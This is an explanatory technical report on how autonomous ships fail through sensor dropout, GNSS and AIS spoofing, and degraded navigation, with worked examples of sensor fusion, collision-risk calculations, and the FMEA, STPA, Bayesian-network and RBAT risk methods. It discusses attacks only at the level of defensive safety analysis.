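# Failure modes of autonomous ships: sensor dropout, AIS spoofing and degraded satellite navigation

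## How an autonomous ship fixes its position, sees other ships and decides

On an autonomous ship, software does some or all of the bridge officers' work. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls such a vessel a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, and defines it as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". The definition appears in IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which governments have been free to apply since 1 July 2026. It covers ships with nobody aboard as well as ships whose crew leaves a single task to software. IMO splits navigation into four tasks that software may take over separately or together: planning the voyage, maintaining awareness of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route.

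All but the first of these rely on live sensor data. A conventional ship carries most of the same sensors, but an officer compares their readings with one another and with the view through the window. On an autonomous ship, software makes that comparison, and a sensor error it misses can affect the steering without anyone having looked at it.

### Ships in service and on trial

Japan has four such ships in commercial service. They belong to MEGURI2040, a programme that the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, launched in 2020 to relieve a shortage of seafarers. All four passed government inspection between December 2025 and March 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). The foundation rates them "Level 4", a term from self-driving cars, meaning that the ship can navigate without human intervention,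 but only in a designated area and under certain conditions.

The ships differ in size, use and route. The Nippon Foundation (2026) lists the *Olympia Dream Seto*, a 65-metre ferry for 500 passengers in the Seto Inland Sea, and the *Mikage*, a container ship of about the same length. The 134.9-metre container ship *Genbu* is the only one designed for autonomy from the start. The largest, the *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, carries wheeled cargo on a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres through thick fog and heavy fishing traffic.

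The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) calls this "fully crewless operations", which is misleading. In *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), published by NYK, one of the shipping companies involved, MEGURI2040 consortium director Satoru Kuwahara explains that the bridge may be empty, but people stay on the ship and step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes less stable. On a typical coastal cargo ship, he expects software to replace one of the two people on each watch, leaving three watchkeepers instead of six. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reported that the ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* detected a ship ahead and rerouted by itself in a demonstration, but its operator will make full use of the functions only once the crew know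 the system better. According to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation*, the developers of the *Hokuren Maru No. 2*'s system reported that it was operational 96 percent of the time in its first tests. That figure is hard to read as a measure of safety without an account of the other 4 percent.

Work on the open ocean is at an earlier stage. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that in June 2026 the Korean firm Avikus, its parent HD Hyundai, Polaris Shipping and the classification society ABS began to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier. Polaris is to use the ship's operating data to decide where the boundary between a manned and an unmanned bridge should lie, allowing for the time a crew needs to respond. The partners have announced a design study but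 no unmanned voyage.

### What each sensor measures

The table's measured ranges and rates for the newer sensors come mostly from small research craft. In *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (2026), an unmanned boat carried a marine radar and a lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. The recordings in *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) add rates for cameras and for an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. The accuracy given for corrected satellite positions comes from *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025), a review of navigation architectures. The other entries reflect ordinary marine practice.

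| Sensor | What it measures | Range and rate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS (satellite navigation) receiver | Own position and time; course and speed over the ground | Worldwide; usually 1 to 10 fixes a second; 1–10 m accuracy with differential corrections | Very faint signals from several satellites |
| AIS (Automatic Identification System) | Other ships' identity, position, course and speed, as they broadcast them | About 10–20 nautical miles; every 2–10 seconds from large ships under way, every 3 minutes at anchor | The sender's own GNSS receiver and settings; a free radio channel |
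| Radar | Distance and bearing of anything that reflects radio waves | Several nautical miles or more on a ship; 50–1,612 m and 0.8 updates a second on the research boat | Own heading; sea state and rain; the target's size and material |
| Camera | Bearing and appearance of objects | Line of sight; 30 frames a second | Light, visibility, a clean lens |
| Lidar | Distance and three-dimensional shape | Reliable to 50 m, patchy to 80 m; 10 scans a second | Clear air |
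| Gyrocompass | Heading, the direction in which the bow points | Own ship; continuous | Power, time to settle, corrections for latitude and speed |
| Speed log | Speed through the water, or over the seabed where it is shallow enough | Own ship; about once a second | A clean sensor under the hull |
| Inertial sensors | Acceleration and rate of turn | Own ship; 100 readings a second | A known starting point; the position error grows with time |

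Radar, cameras and lidar detect physical objects. AIS relays what other ships broadcast about themselves, so a boat without a transmitter doesn't appear on it, and a ship with a bad position fix appears in the wrong place. Radar can detect some of the missing boats, but *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) points out that it can miss wooden hulls and floating debris. Cameras pick up many of these small objects, but glare, reflections and spray degrade the image, and a single camera gives only a rough distance. Lidar measures distance precisely, but a ship at 15 knots (nautical miles an hour) covers lidar's 80-metre range in about ten seconds, so it is useful for berthing and close quarters but very little use for meeting another ship at sea.

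How a radar is mounted also affects what it can detect. The radar on the research boat worked properly but had a 65-degree blind sector astern, where it intermittently lost nearby vessels.

### One satellite fix, many users

For many purposes, the eight rows of the table represent fewer than eight separate sources of information, because a single GNSS receiver commonly supplies data to most of the equipment on the bridge.

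| User of the GNSS fix | What it takes | What follows if the fix is wrong and no alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic chart | Own position | The ship's symbol sits in safe water while the hull is elsewhere |
| Own AIS transmitter | Position, time, course and speed over the ground | Other ships and shore stations receive the wrong position |
| Autopilot, when it follows a track | Distance from the planned line | The ship steers away from the line to cancel an error that does not exist |
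| Clock for sensors and data logs | Time | Software combines measurements from different moments |
| Gyrocompass, on many ships | Latitude and speed for its corrections | A heading error, usually small |
| Fusion software | Own position, to place radar and camera targets on the map | Radar and AIS show the same ship in two places |

An officer or a program that checks the chart against the ship's own AIS broadcast therefore compares the receiver with itself. The two will agree no matter how wrong the fix is. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event corrupts several inputs at once, so they can no longer be used to check one another. The clock is the least visible of these links. *Near-Shore Mapping*, for example, synchronised every sensor to GNSS time, including the cameras and the lidar, which have no other connection with satellites.

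With a bad satellite fix, software can still work out whether another ship is on a collision course. It uses radar, cameras and lidar, which measure other objects relative to the ship, and the compass, log and inertial sensors, which depend little or not at all on satellites. Avoiding a charted rock is harder because the software must place the ship on the chart. Without GNSS, it has to do so from landmarks, depth soundings or a position carried forward from the last good fix.

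### From detections to tracks

Sensor fusion combines separate detections into a track for each nearby ship, giving its position, speed and course. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete shipboard system of this kind, tested on 135 minutes of AIS, radar and video data from waters around Zhoushan, China.

The first step decides which AIS report and which radar echo belong to the same ship. For each possible pair, the software takes the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, divides each by the error it expects in that quantity, and combines the four into one number:

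D = √[(Δlat/σ_lat)² + (Δlon/σ_lon)² + (Δspeed/σ_speed)² + (Δcourse/σ_course)²]

Here Δ is the difference between the AIS and radar values, and σ is the expected error. The method discards pairs with D above 3. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching procedure, then selects the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total D from the rest.

The second step averages the radar and AIS positions, giving more weight to the more precise one. The weight of AIS is σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ_a²), where σ_r² and σ_a² are the error variances of radar and AIS. The radar variance grows with distance, while the AIS variance stays constant because the error comes from the other ship's GNSS receiver. In the last step, a neural network finds ships in the camera image, and the software matches them with the fused tracks by bearing and approximate distance.

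The constants in such a system determine how much effect a false input can have. Liu and colleagues set the expected error in latitude to 0.005, which, if the unit is degrees, lets two reports lie 0.9 nautical miles apart and still count as one ship, provided everything else agrees. They set the AIS variance to 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ and the smallest radar variance to 8.1 × 10⁻⁵. With these values, radar never contributes more than about one part in 8,000 to the fused position, although they write that the fused result relies more on radar at close range. A wrong AIS position that passed the matching step would therefore enter the track almost unchanged, even if the radar position was correct.

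When one of the two sources disappears, the software extends the last fused track in a straight line and blends it with the remaining source. The weight of the old track falls as e^(−0.5Δt), where Δt is the time since the loss. If Δt is in seconds, the weight is 61 percent after one second and 8 percent after five. Blending prevents a sudden jump in the displayed track, but for a few seconds the output is partly an estimate.

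A gyrocompass measures heading, the direction in which the bow points. Course over the ground is the direction in which the ship moves. In a two-knot cross-current, a ship that makes ten knots through the water moves about 11 degrees off its heading. Liu and colleagues use the gyrocompass reading as course over the ground, which is correct only when wind and current do not push the ship sideways.

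Before any of this, the system rejects incomplete messages and values outside a permitted range. A false position a few hundred metres from the true one can pass these filters because it is neither missing nor impossible. In their review *Sensors and AI Techniques for Situational Awareness in Autonomous Ships*, Thombre, Zhao and colleagues (2022) therefore give perception a second purpose, alongside awareness of the surroundings, of monitoring the integrity of the sensor system itself.

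### Closest approach and the collision regulations

From the tracks, software predicts where each ship will be. The simplest prediction, and the usual one for judging risk, assumes that both ships hold their course and speed. Let r be the position of the other ship relative to one's own (its position minus one's own), and v its relative velocity (its velocity minus one's own). After a time t the distance between them is |r + vt|. Setting the derivative of the squared distance to zero gives the time to the closest point of approach, TCPA, and inserting that time gives the distance there, DCPA:

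TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

DCPA = |r + v·TCPA|

r·v is the scalar product of the two vectors, the bars denote the length of a vector, and v·TCPA is the velocity multiplied by the time. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If v is zero, the distance stays constant and TCPA is undefined.

Suppose an autonomous ship steers north at 12 knots, and another ship, 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north, steers west at 9 knots. Then r = (3, 4), v = (−9, −12), r·v = −75 and |v|² = 225. TCPA is 20 minutes and DCPA is zero, so the ships are on course to collide. If AIS places the other ship half a nautical mile too far east, r becomes (3.5, 4), TCPA becomes 21.2 minutes and DCPA becomes 0.4 nautical miles, or about 740 metres. A planner with a safety limit of 500 metres would then hold its course. In the NavEYE waters, an offset of this size would also pass the matching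 step above if speeds and courses agreed.

Radar measures r directly. Software calculates r from AIS data by subtracting the ship's own GNSS position from the position the other ship reports, so an error in either ship's receiver causes an error in r.

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREG) set out what a ship must do about a collision risk. Every ship must keep a proper lookout and proceed at a safe speed. A risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, which corresponds to a DCPA near zero. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard. When they cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, if it can, avoids passing ahead. In the example above, one's own ship gives way, normally by turning to starboard and passing astern of the other. An overtaking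 ship keeps clear of the one it overtakes. The ship with the right of way, called the stand-on ship, must at first keep its course and speed. It may act once the other is clearly failing to give way, and must act when the other can no longer avoid the collision alone. Power-driven ships also give way to vessels that are fishing, sailing or unable to manoeuvre freely. When ships cannot see each other in fog, none has the right of way. The regulations require early and substantial action and a "safe distance" but give no figure for either, so the developers of an autonomous ship must choose the limits for DCPA and TCPA.

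### From the planned route to the rudder

A classical collision-avoidance planner tests a set of possible courses and speeds. For each option, it computes how close every tracked ship would come (DCPA) and how soon (TCPA). It discards manoeuvres that break the regulations or lead into shallow water, then selects the one that deviates least from the route and sends the control system a new series of waypoints.

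*Risk mitigation by design of autonomous maritime automation systems* (Dittmann and Blanke, 2022) describes that last stage for the *GreenHopper*, a 12-metre Danish harbour ferry for 25 passengers. Heading control, the ordinary autopilot, keeps the bow on a set direction and can run on the compass alone. Track control keeps the ship on the line between two waypoints. It corrects for wind and current by using the cross-track error, the ship's sideways distance from that line. At low speed, a third function controls position and heading together to bring the ferry alongside.

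Track control can turn a false position into a movement of the ship. If the fix drifts slowly to the east, the controller measures a growing error and steers west to correct it. The display then shows the ship exactly on its line, although the ship is actually west of it. On the *GreenHopper*, cameras, radar and lidar detect objects all around the ferry. The navigation software compares these objects with the chart, GNSS and AIS, so it may detect a disagreement.

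So far, machine learning is used in this chain mainly to process camera images. In NavEYE, the ship detector is a neural network, while the matching and weighted averaging use formulas that an engineer can inspect. Liu and colleagues note that learned methods for matching AIS with radar exist, but need so much labelled data and computing power that they are difficult to run in real time on a ship. NYK describes a similar division on a new car carrier, which uses AI for image recognition and automatic analysis of radar targets, followed by avoidance planning and automatic manoeuvring under crew supervision, with an immediate switch to manual control. NYK does not say whether the planner is learned. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* puts artificial intelligence at the core of decision-making, which fits the research literature better than the systems described here. Decision components that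 learn to choose manoeuvres from training data or simulation have a large literature but remain largely a research subject.

### When the radar stops: the terms of the MASS Code

IMO has defined terms for what happens when part of this chain fails. A ship that loses its radar can illustrate them.

For example, an autonomous container ship is following a coastal route in daylight and good visibility, and salt water has begun to corrode a connector in its radar scanner. The corrosion is a fault, an abnormal condition that can cause an item to fail, but the radar still works. Some days later the connector breaks and the echoes stop. This is a failure, "the loss of the ability of an item to perform the specified function".

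How serious a failure is depends on two sets of limits. The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a single system can work as intended, including breakdowns of its own components. The operational envelope (OE) describes the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship, including the weather, the traffic and the division of work between people and machines. If the designers specified the collision-avoidance software for use only with a working radar, losing the radar puts the software outside its ODD. The ship may still be inside its OE if the OE allows a daylight passage at reduced speed with cameras, AIS and an officer on watch. IMO calls that combination a degraded state, meaning a deviation from normal operation that could lead to a fallback state but has not yet done so.

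Then fog comes down and the cameras lose sight of the traffic. The ship is now outside its envelope, which does not cover fog without radar, so it must enter a fallback state that the designers have defined and tested in advance. It might stop in open water or anchor. There may be several such states, and none of them may carry an intolerable risk. If the anchor drags and the ship cannot maintain the fallback state, a contingency plan takes over. If the ship instead sails on through the fog at its old speed, it is in an unsafe state, because it is outside its envelope, in no fallback state, and liable to cause an accident unless someone corrects the situation.

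The Code does not use these terms quite consistently, and its definitions are the better guide. A passage on redundancy gives "fallback state" as another name for continued operation at reduced performance, which under the definitions would often be only a degraded state.

The sequence also relies on the system detecting whether it is operating within its ODD, which IMO expects every autonomous system to be able to do. A silent radar is easy to detect, but a smooth, plausible and false position from a GNSS receiver is harder to detect. A ship relying on that position could leave its envelope and enter an unsafe state while every display on the bridge showed normal operation.

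## How failure modes are listed and ranked

Before an autonomous ship sails, its designers have to work out how each input can go wrong and which failures to address first. IMO's MASS Code calls for them to do a risk assessment, for which several methods exist. Most were developed for machinery and conventional software, and they work less well for false radio signals and machine-learning software.

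### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military introduced in the late 1940s, produces a table with one line for each way each part can fail. For each line, the analyst assumes that one part fails in one way and traces the consequences up to the whole ship.

The first column of the table lists the item, which can be a component such as an antenna or a function such as supplying the position. The next columns give the failure mode, which is the particular way the item stops doing its job, and the cause. Two columns then cover the local effect, which is what the neighbouring equipment receives or does, and the effect on the ship, which is where the vessel goes and what it may hit. The detection column describes how the crew or the software would notice the failure, and the mitigation column describes what would then limit the harm.

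The specimen below has one item, the GNSS position that feeds the track controller, so it leaves out the first column.

| Mode | Cause | Local effect | Effect on the ship | Detection | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Broken antenna cable; jamming | No position arrives; the receiver raises an alarm | Track control stops; the ship can still hold a heading | Immediate, from the alarm or the missing messages | Second receiver (helps with the cable, not with jamming); position carried forward from compass and log |
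| Frozen | Software fault that repeats the last good message | A valid-looking position that never changes | Track control keeps correcting an error that never shrinks, and the ship crosses its line | Position stands still while the log shows speed; old time stamp | Reject old data, then proceed as for a lost position |
| Offset | Wrong chart datum in the receiver's settings; GNSS spoofing | Position wrong by a constant distance | The ship follows a line parallel to the planned one, perhaps over a shoal | Radar distances to charted landmarks; depth soundings | Position from landmarks; more room around dangers |
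| Slowly drifting | GNSS spoofing with a growing error; an inertial unit that runs too long without correction | The error grows too gradually to look like a jump | Track control steers the ship off its line, in the direction opposite to the error | Hard; needs comparison over time with a source independent of GNSS | As for an offset, with a limit on how long the ship relies on one source |

Whether an event is listed as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the item. In an analysis of the antenna cable, a break is the failure mode and the lost position is its effect, but in an analysis of the track controller, the lost position is a cause. A list for a whole ship needs one level of detail throughout, or the same event will appear under several names.

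A failure mode with two causes often needs two lines in the list, because a safeguard against one cause may not work against the other. For example, a second receiver with its own antenna protects against a broken cable but not against jamming, which reaches both antennas.

FMEA also considers failures one at a time. When analysts trace the effects of a frozen position reading, they assume that the radar, compass and speed log are all working. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023) identifies this as a notable limitation, because a real failure may have several causes at once.

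### The risk priority number

Designers cannot work on every line of the table at once. The customary ranking gives each line three scores, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), and multiplies them into a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

The scores usually run from 1 to 10. A high D means that the failure is hard to notice.

Suppose a team gives the offset position 9 for severity because it can put the ship aground, 3 for occurrence, and 4 for detection because this ship checks its position against radar landmarks. The product is 108. The team gives the lost position 6 for severity because it slows the ship down, 6 for occurrence because it happens often, and 3 for detection because it is usually noticed. That product is also 108. The offset position calls for an independent source of position, while the lost position may need only a better antenna and more maintenance.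 A company that can afford only one of these remedies can't use the equal scores to choose between them.

A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but multiplying ranks treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has established. Low scores on the other factors can also outweigh a deadly consequence. A failure that sinks the ship but is rare and easily noticed, with scores of 10, 1 and 2, gets 20 points, while a minor fault with three scores of 3 gets 27. The car industry's joint FMEA handbook of 2019 replaced the product of the scores with a table of priorities that considers severity first.

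The Dalian and Trondheim study used shorter scales, with severity and detection scored from 1 to 5 and occurrence from 1 to 3. Multiplying the three scores gives only 26 different products from 75 possible combinations, so ties are common. A ship captain, a chief mate and two associate professors gave the scores, and only one of them had experience developing software. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* presents the results only as a demonstration and recommends that system and software engineers take part in any real assessment.

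### Unsafe commands from healthy parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson set out in 2011, starts with an accident and identifies the commands that could lead to it, whether or not any part is broken. *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (Park and Kim, 2025) divides the method into four steps.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a grounding, and the hazards that can lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the system that designers can do something about, such as the ship being closer to charted shallow water than its safety margin allows. A rock is therefore not a hazard in this sense.

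The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what. Commands pass down from a remote operator to the navigation software, then to the track controller and the rudder, while feedback passes up from GNSS, compass, log and radar. Each controller, human or software, has a process model, which represents the current state of whatever it controls. The track controller's model consists of the ship's position, heading and distance from the planned line. Park and Kim's diagram also includes the management companies, the flag state and the port authorities.

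In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions by considering four ways each command can be dangerous. The table applies these four ways to steering commands near a shoal, using the four position faults from the FMEA specimen.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Position fault that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The ship sails straight past its turning point | Lost: the software never registers that it has reached the point |
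| Someone gives it when it does harm | The ship leaves a line it was following correctly | Slowly drifting: the software corrects an error that does not exist |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ship turns 200 metres too soon | Offset along the track |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The ship returns to its line and carries on across it | Frozen: the measured error never shrinks |

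The last step produces loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. In one scenario for the early turn, counterfeit signals shift the computed position 200 metres forward along the track. The receiver decodes the signals correctly and calculates the position they imply. The track controller compares this position with the route and orders the turn when it matches the planned turning point. The rudder responds, and the ship runs onto the shoal. Nothing on board has failed, since every part performed its specified function, but the controller was using the wrong position for the ship.

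The analyst derives a design constraint from such a scenario. For example, the software might have to confirm a turn near shallow water using a sensor that does not depend on satellites.

An FMEA can also include spoofing. The specimen does so under "offset", but only because the analyst already had spoofing in mind. Someone who asks how a receiver breaks has no particular reason to think of one that works perfectly on counterfeit signals. STPA leads the analyst to ask what would happen if the feedback were false, but the analyst may still not apply that question to GNSS.

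### What the lists contain in practice

*Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* applied both methods to the obstacle detection module of an autonomous navigation system. The FMEA listed seven failure modes: missed obstacles, false alarms, wrong classification, late results, an unstable algorithm, poor performance in adverse conditions and inadequate coverage. The local effect of wrong classification is an error about an obstacle's type or size. The ship may then respond inappropriately or let the obstacle come too close, which may lead to a collision. False alarms threaten safety less directly, but frequent ones make the ship less efficient.

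For the STPA, the researchers drew a control structure with 18 software modules and examined a single control action, the supply of obstacle information. They found 10 ways this action could be unsafe and 20 scenarios that could lead to a loss. In one scenario, a design or programming error lengthens the processing time, and the information arrives after the obstacle has entered the ship's safety zone.

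The two lists partly overlapped. Only the STPA listed incomplete information and objects that the module detects one moment and misses the next, while the unstable algorithm and the inadequate coverage appeared only in the FMEA. The FMEA also recorded how people or tests might catch each failure, which STPA leaves out because analysts using it assume that safeguards may not work.

This result seems to conflict with a claim that Park and Kim repeat from the STPA literature, that STPA finds every accident scenario the older techniques can detect, plus others, with less effort. One case study by one team cannot settle the question, and some of the differences may only be in wording, since an FMEA analyst could have listed "intermittent detection" as a failure mode. But the result is a good reason to use both methods.

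Park and Kim analyse ships in a degraded state, such as one that has lost its radar but can still sail safely. They used expert workshops, IMO documents and the maritime safety literature to identify 10 hazards, 31 unsafe control actions and 92 loss scenarios. They conclude that the main dangers are lost situational awareness, delayed commands, poor coordination between systems, and ship and shore working from different information. In one scenario, a remote operator misunderstands the ship's status and orders it to accelerate and turn at the same time.

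The hazards include sensor failure and cyber threats, but none of the 92 scenarios mentions a false GNSS position or a false AIS message. The closest scenarios are a reaction to a nonexistent obstacle, abnormal movement when sensors disagree, and a false navigation command sent by a hacker.

The gap probably comes from how Park and Kim wrote the scenarios. Most describe what happens after the unsafe command, such as a ship drifting towards shallow water, and include little about its causes, which is where false data would belong. The total of 92 is also too high because some scenarios are counted twice. Four scenarios for failed sensors repeat the four for failed propulsion word for word, although a ship that has lost its sensors but still has its engine need not drift. Two more appear under both navigation and cybersecurity. Park and Kim warn that STPA can miss events outside the structure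 an analyst has drawn, and that operating data from autonomous ships are extremely scarce.

### One cause, several failures

A jammer can disable both of a ship's GNSS receivers at once, so the chance of losing both can't be found by multiplying their separate failure rates. If each receiver fails on one voyage in 100, multiplying gives one voyage in 10,000 for both, but that figure is valid only if the failures are independent.

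A Bayesian network is a way to put such a shared cause into the calculation. It is a diagram in which each node stands for an event and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Every node has a table of probabilities that depend only on the nodes with arrows pointing to it, its parents. The probability of any complete combination of events is the product of these entries:

p(x₁, …, x_D) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(x_D | parents of x_D)

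For the two receivers, the network needs a third node for the jammer, with an arrow to each receiver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ship meets a jammer on one voyage in 100, and that the jammer always disables both receivers. On the other 99 voyages the receivers fail independently, as before. The probability of losing both is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0101

or about one voyage in 99, roughly 100 times the first estimate. A third receiver of the same kind would bring the figure down only from 1.01 to 1.00 percent, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the jammer.

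Analysts can also use the network to work backwards from what the crew observes. If failures were independent, the second receiver would still have a 1 percent chance of being dead after the first was lost. With the jammer in the model, that chance rises to about 51 percent. Software that switches to the second receiver after an alarm on the first should therefore not assume that the second works.

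*Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* merged its two lists into a network of this kind. Causes lead to failure modes and unsafe control actions, which lead to hazards and then to losses. Where both methods had found the same thing, such as an obstacle entering the safety zone, the researchers combined the entries into one node. They did not fill in the probabilities, because data on such software failures are hard to obtain, and they plan to use expert judgement instead. The network therefore shows possible causes but cannot yet rank them.

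### Rating a ship without probabilities

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned the classification society DNV to develop the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), a method for judging whether new uses of automation and remote control are at least as safe as conventional shipping. EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) explains that DNV abandoned the usual definition of risk as probability times consequence because many risks of autonomous ships will stem from software, and their probability is inherently hard to predict.

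*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) groups the current version's 19 steps into five parts. The analyst first describes what the ship does on a voyage and which person or program performs each action. In the second part, the hazard analysis, the analyst applies eight guidewords to each action, such as "not provided" and "too much/too little", much as in STPA. The analyst also considers six kinds of cause, from random hardware failures to deliberate acts, and identifies the worst credible outcome if nothing intervenes. In the last three parts, the analyst looks for measures that would prevent this outcome, rates the risk, and decides what to change.

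The rating combines severity, exposure and the effectiveness of mitigation measures. Severity ranges from a single minor injury to more than one death, with similar scales for damage to the environment and the ship. Exposure is the share of operating time in a given phase of the voyage that the ship spends in surroundings where the accident can happen. A ship cannot run aground in deep water, for example. Exposure is low below 1 percent and high above 10 percent. Effectiveness is "moderate" at best if the only measure is fault handling inside the failed system. It is "medium" with one independent measure that works regardless of the cause and "high" with two, and the scale continues to "extremely high" with four.

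Much therefore depends on which measures count as independent. Kvinnesland and colleagues check whether two measures share components, surroundings (including radio jamming), supporting systems such as power, or a design. They warn that two GPS systems of different design and manufacture may still fail in the same way on unexpected input, because both had to meet very similar requirements. They propose functional diversity, which means solving the same problem by different principles, for example by comparing GPS with an inertial system. They also allow no more measures than there are independent ways to detect the problem, so five emergency procedures triggered by the same alarm count as one.

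The slowly drifting position shows how strict this is. Suppose the ship is on a coastal route, where exposure to shallow water is high and the worst outcome is a grounding. Its designers propose four measures:

- a second GNSS receiver
- a grounding alarm from the electronic chart
- an alarm from the echo sounder, which measures the depth under the keel
- a remote operator who compares the radar picture with the chart

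The second receiver can receive the same false signals, and the chart alarm uses the same false position, so neither counts as a measure. The echo sounder and the operator do not rely on GNSS, so both count, and the rating is "high". If the operator looks at the screen only when an alarm sounds, the operator no longer counts and the rating falls to "medium". Counting the echo sounder also assumes that it warns early enough for the ship to stop, which it may not do on a steep coast.

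In their worked example of a ship without a valid voyage plan, Kvinnesland and colleagues list three measures but take credit for only two, because the first and third may share a cause. They leave the designers to do a detailed search for common causes, covering the position, chart and echo sounder data.

RBAT's weak point is how it counts measures. By default, each measure that qualifies raises the rating by one level, and analysts make a yes-or-no judgement about whether it qualifies, often before anyone has chosen the equipment. They may argue for other values if they document their reasons. The count still makes an unfounded claim of redundancy easy to find, because someone has to write down why two measures are independent.

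### When the failure is deliberate

A failure rate describes many similar parts under similar conditions. Engineers can count how many antenna cables break in a year and expect roughly the same number the next year. Deliberate attacks have no such rate, because people who jam or falsify signals choose the time and place and can change their method when ships adapt.

Any score that includes a frequency is hard to assign to spoofing, because how often spoofing happens depends on place and politics. In an FMEA, its occurrence score might be 1 on one coast and 9 on another, and a political crisis could reverse the two within a week. RBAT avoids probabilities of failure, but its exposure levels have a similar problem. A ship that spends less than 1 percent of a phase in a narrow channel gets the lowest exposure level. That is reasonable for a random fault but not for an attack, because an attacker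 who wants to ground the ship will wait until it enters the channel.

The objection is weaker when the ship is not the target. Interference meant for somebody else reaches any vessel in range, and a shipping company can estimate from recent voyages how often this happens on a route. The estimate helps with planning next month's voyages but is of little use for certifying a ship that will sail for 25 years.

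Analysts using RBAT assume that the unsafe condition has already arisen and ask what would stop it from becoming an accident. This approach makes sense whether the cause is a worn connector or a hostile transmitter. Kvinnesland and colleagues want analysts to consider GNSS jamming and spoofing for any function that involves observing the ship's position, but they leave most hacking to a separate security analysis.

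Other analysts start from the attacks. iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), published guidelines in 2023 for remotely controlled ships without a crew. The guidelines keep the FMEA table but take its failure modes from two public catalogues by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK lists techniques for attacking computer systems, and ATLAS lists techniques for attacking machine learning. The analysts divided the ship into its smallest units, rated the attacks on each by likelihood, impact and detectability, and added up the results. They obtained more than 5,000 risk values, all but a few dozen of them low.

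| Component | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and situation awareness system | 427 | 32 | 2 |
| Radar | 604 | 0 | 0 |
| AIS | 414 | 0 | 0 |
| GNSS | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Lidar | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor fusion | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The GNSS figures are hard to reconcile with the guidelines' own text, which describes satellite signals as the most exposed target and jamming as needing very little expertise. The counts seem to reflect the type of device more than the danger. Each of the ship's four AI servers has between 456 and 461 risks, whether it runs the engine or the mooring gear, and each of the five network switches has 83. A radio receiver matches far fewer entries in a catalogue of computer attacks than a computer does, however easy those attacks are to carry out.

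iTrust, SUTD also classed components with more than 600 low risks as high-risk, which brings in the radar with 604. GNSS reaches the top tier of the checklist only as part of the navigation and situation awareness system. The shore control centre is in the top tier by assumption, since the calculation left it out. The guidelines are more useful for their list of attacks and countermeasures than for their arithmetic.

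MaCRA (Maritime Cyber-Risk Assessment), a model by Kimberly Tam and Kevin Jones of the University of Plymouth, rates risk by how vulnerable a ship's systems are, how easily someone could exploit them, and what the attacker would gain. Two ships with identical receivers can therefore have different risks if only one carries valuable cargo or sails near a conflict. Tam and Jones have also applied the model to designs for autonomous ships. Analysts must still judge ease and reward, and an attacker's motives may be hard to guess. But analysts can give reasons for these judgements and revise them when equipment becomes cheaper or a route becomes contested, which they can't do with an invented frequency.

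### Learned components

When a pump or an antenna fails, an engineer can usually say which part broke and what it did before it failed. A neural network that mistakes a fishing boat for a buoy has no broken part, because the error comes from the function it learned in training, which gives the wrong output for that image.

The practical solution is to list failure modes at the outputs. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* did this for obstacle detection, using terms such as "missed", "false" and "late", which apply to both learned and conventional detectors. The neighbouring columns, such as causes, are harder to fill in. The study lists limited diversity of the training data and an algorithm that cannot tell obstacles apart as causes, but these could explain almost any mistake, so an engineer cannot use them to predict which boats the detector will miss. The study also identifies gaps, including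 wrong labels, biased data and the choice of learning method, and concludes that it has not fully addressed the risks specific to AI.

Occurrence is also hard to score, because how often a detector errs depends on what it sees. An error rate measured in a sunny fjord may not hold in a crowded strait at dusk. In RBAT's terms, this is a systematic failure, which is present in the system from the start but appears only in particular circumstances. Kvinnesland and colleagues consider the probability of such failures difficult to quantify for any software, whether or not it uses machine learning.

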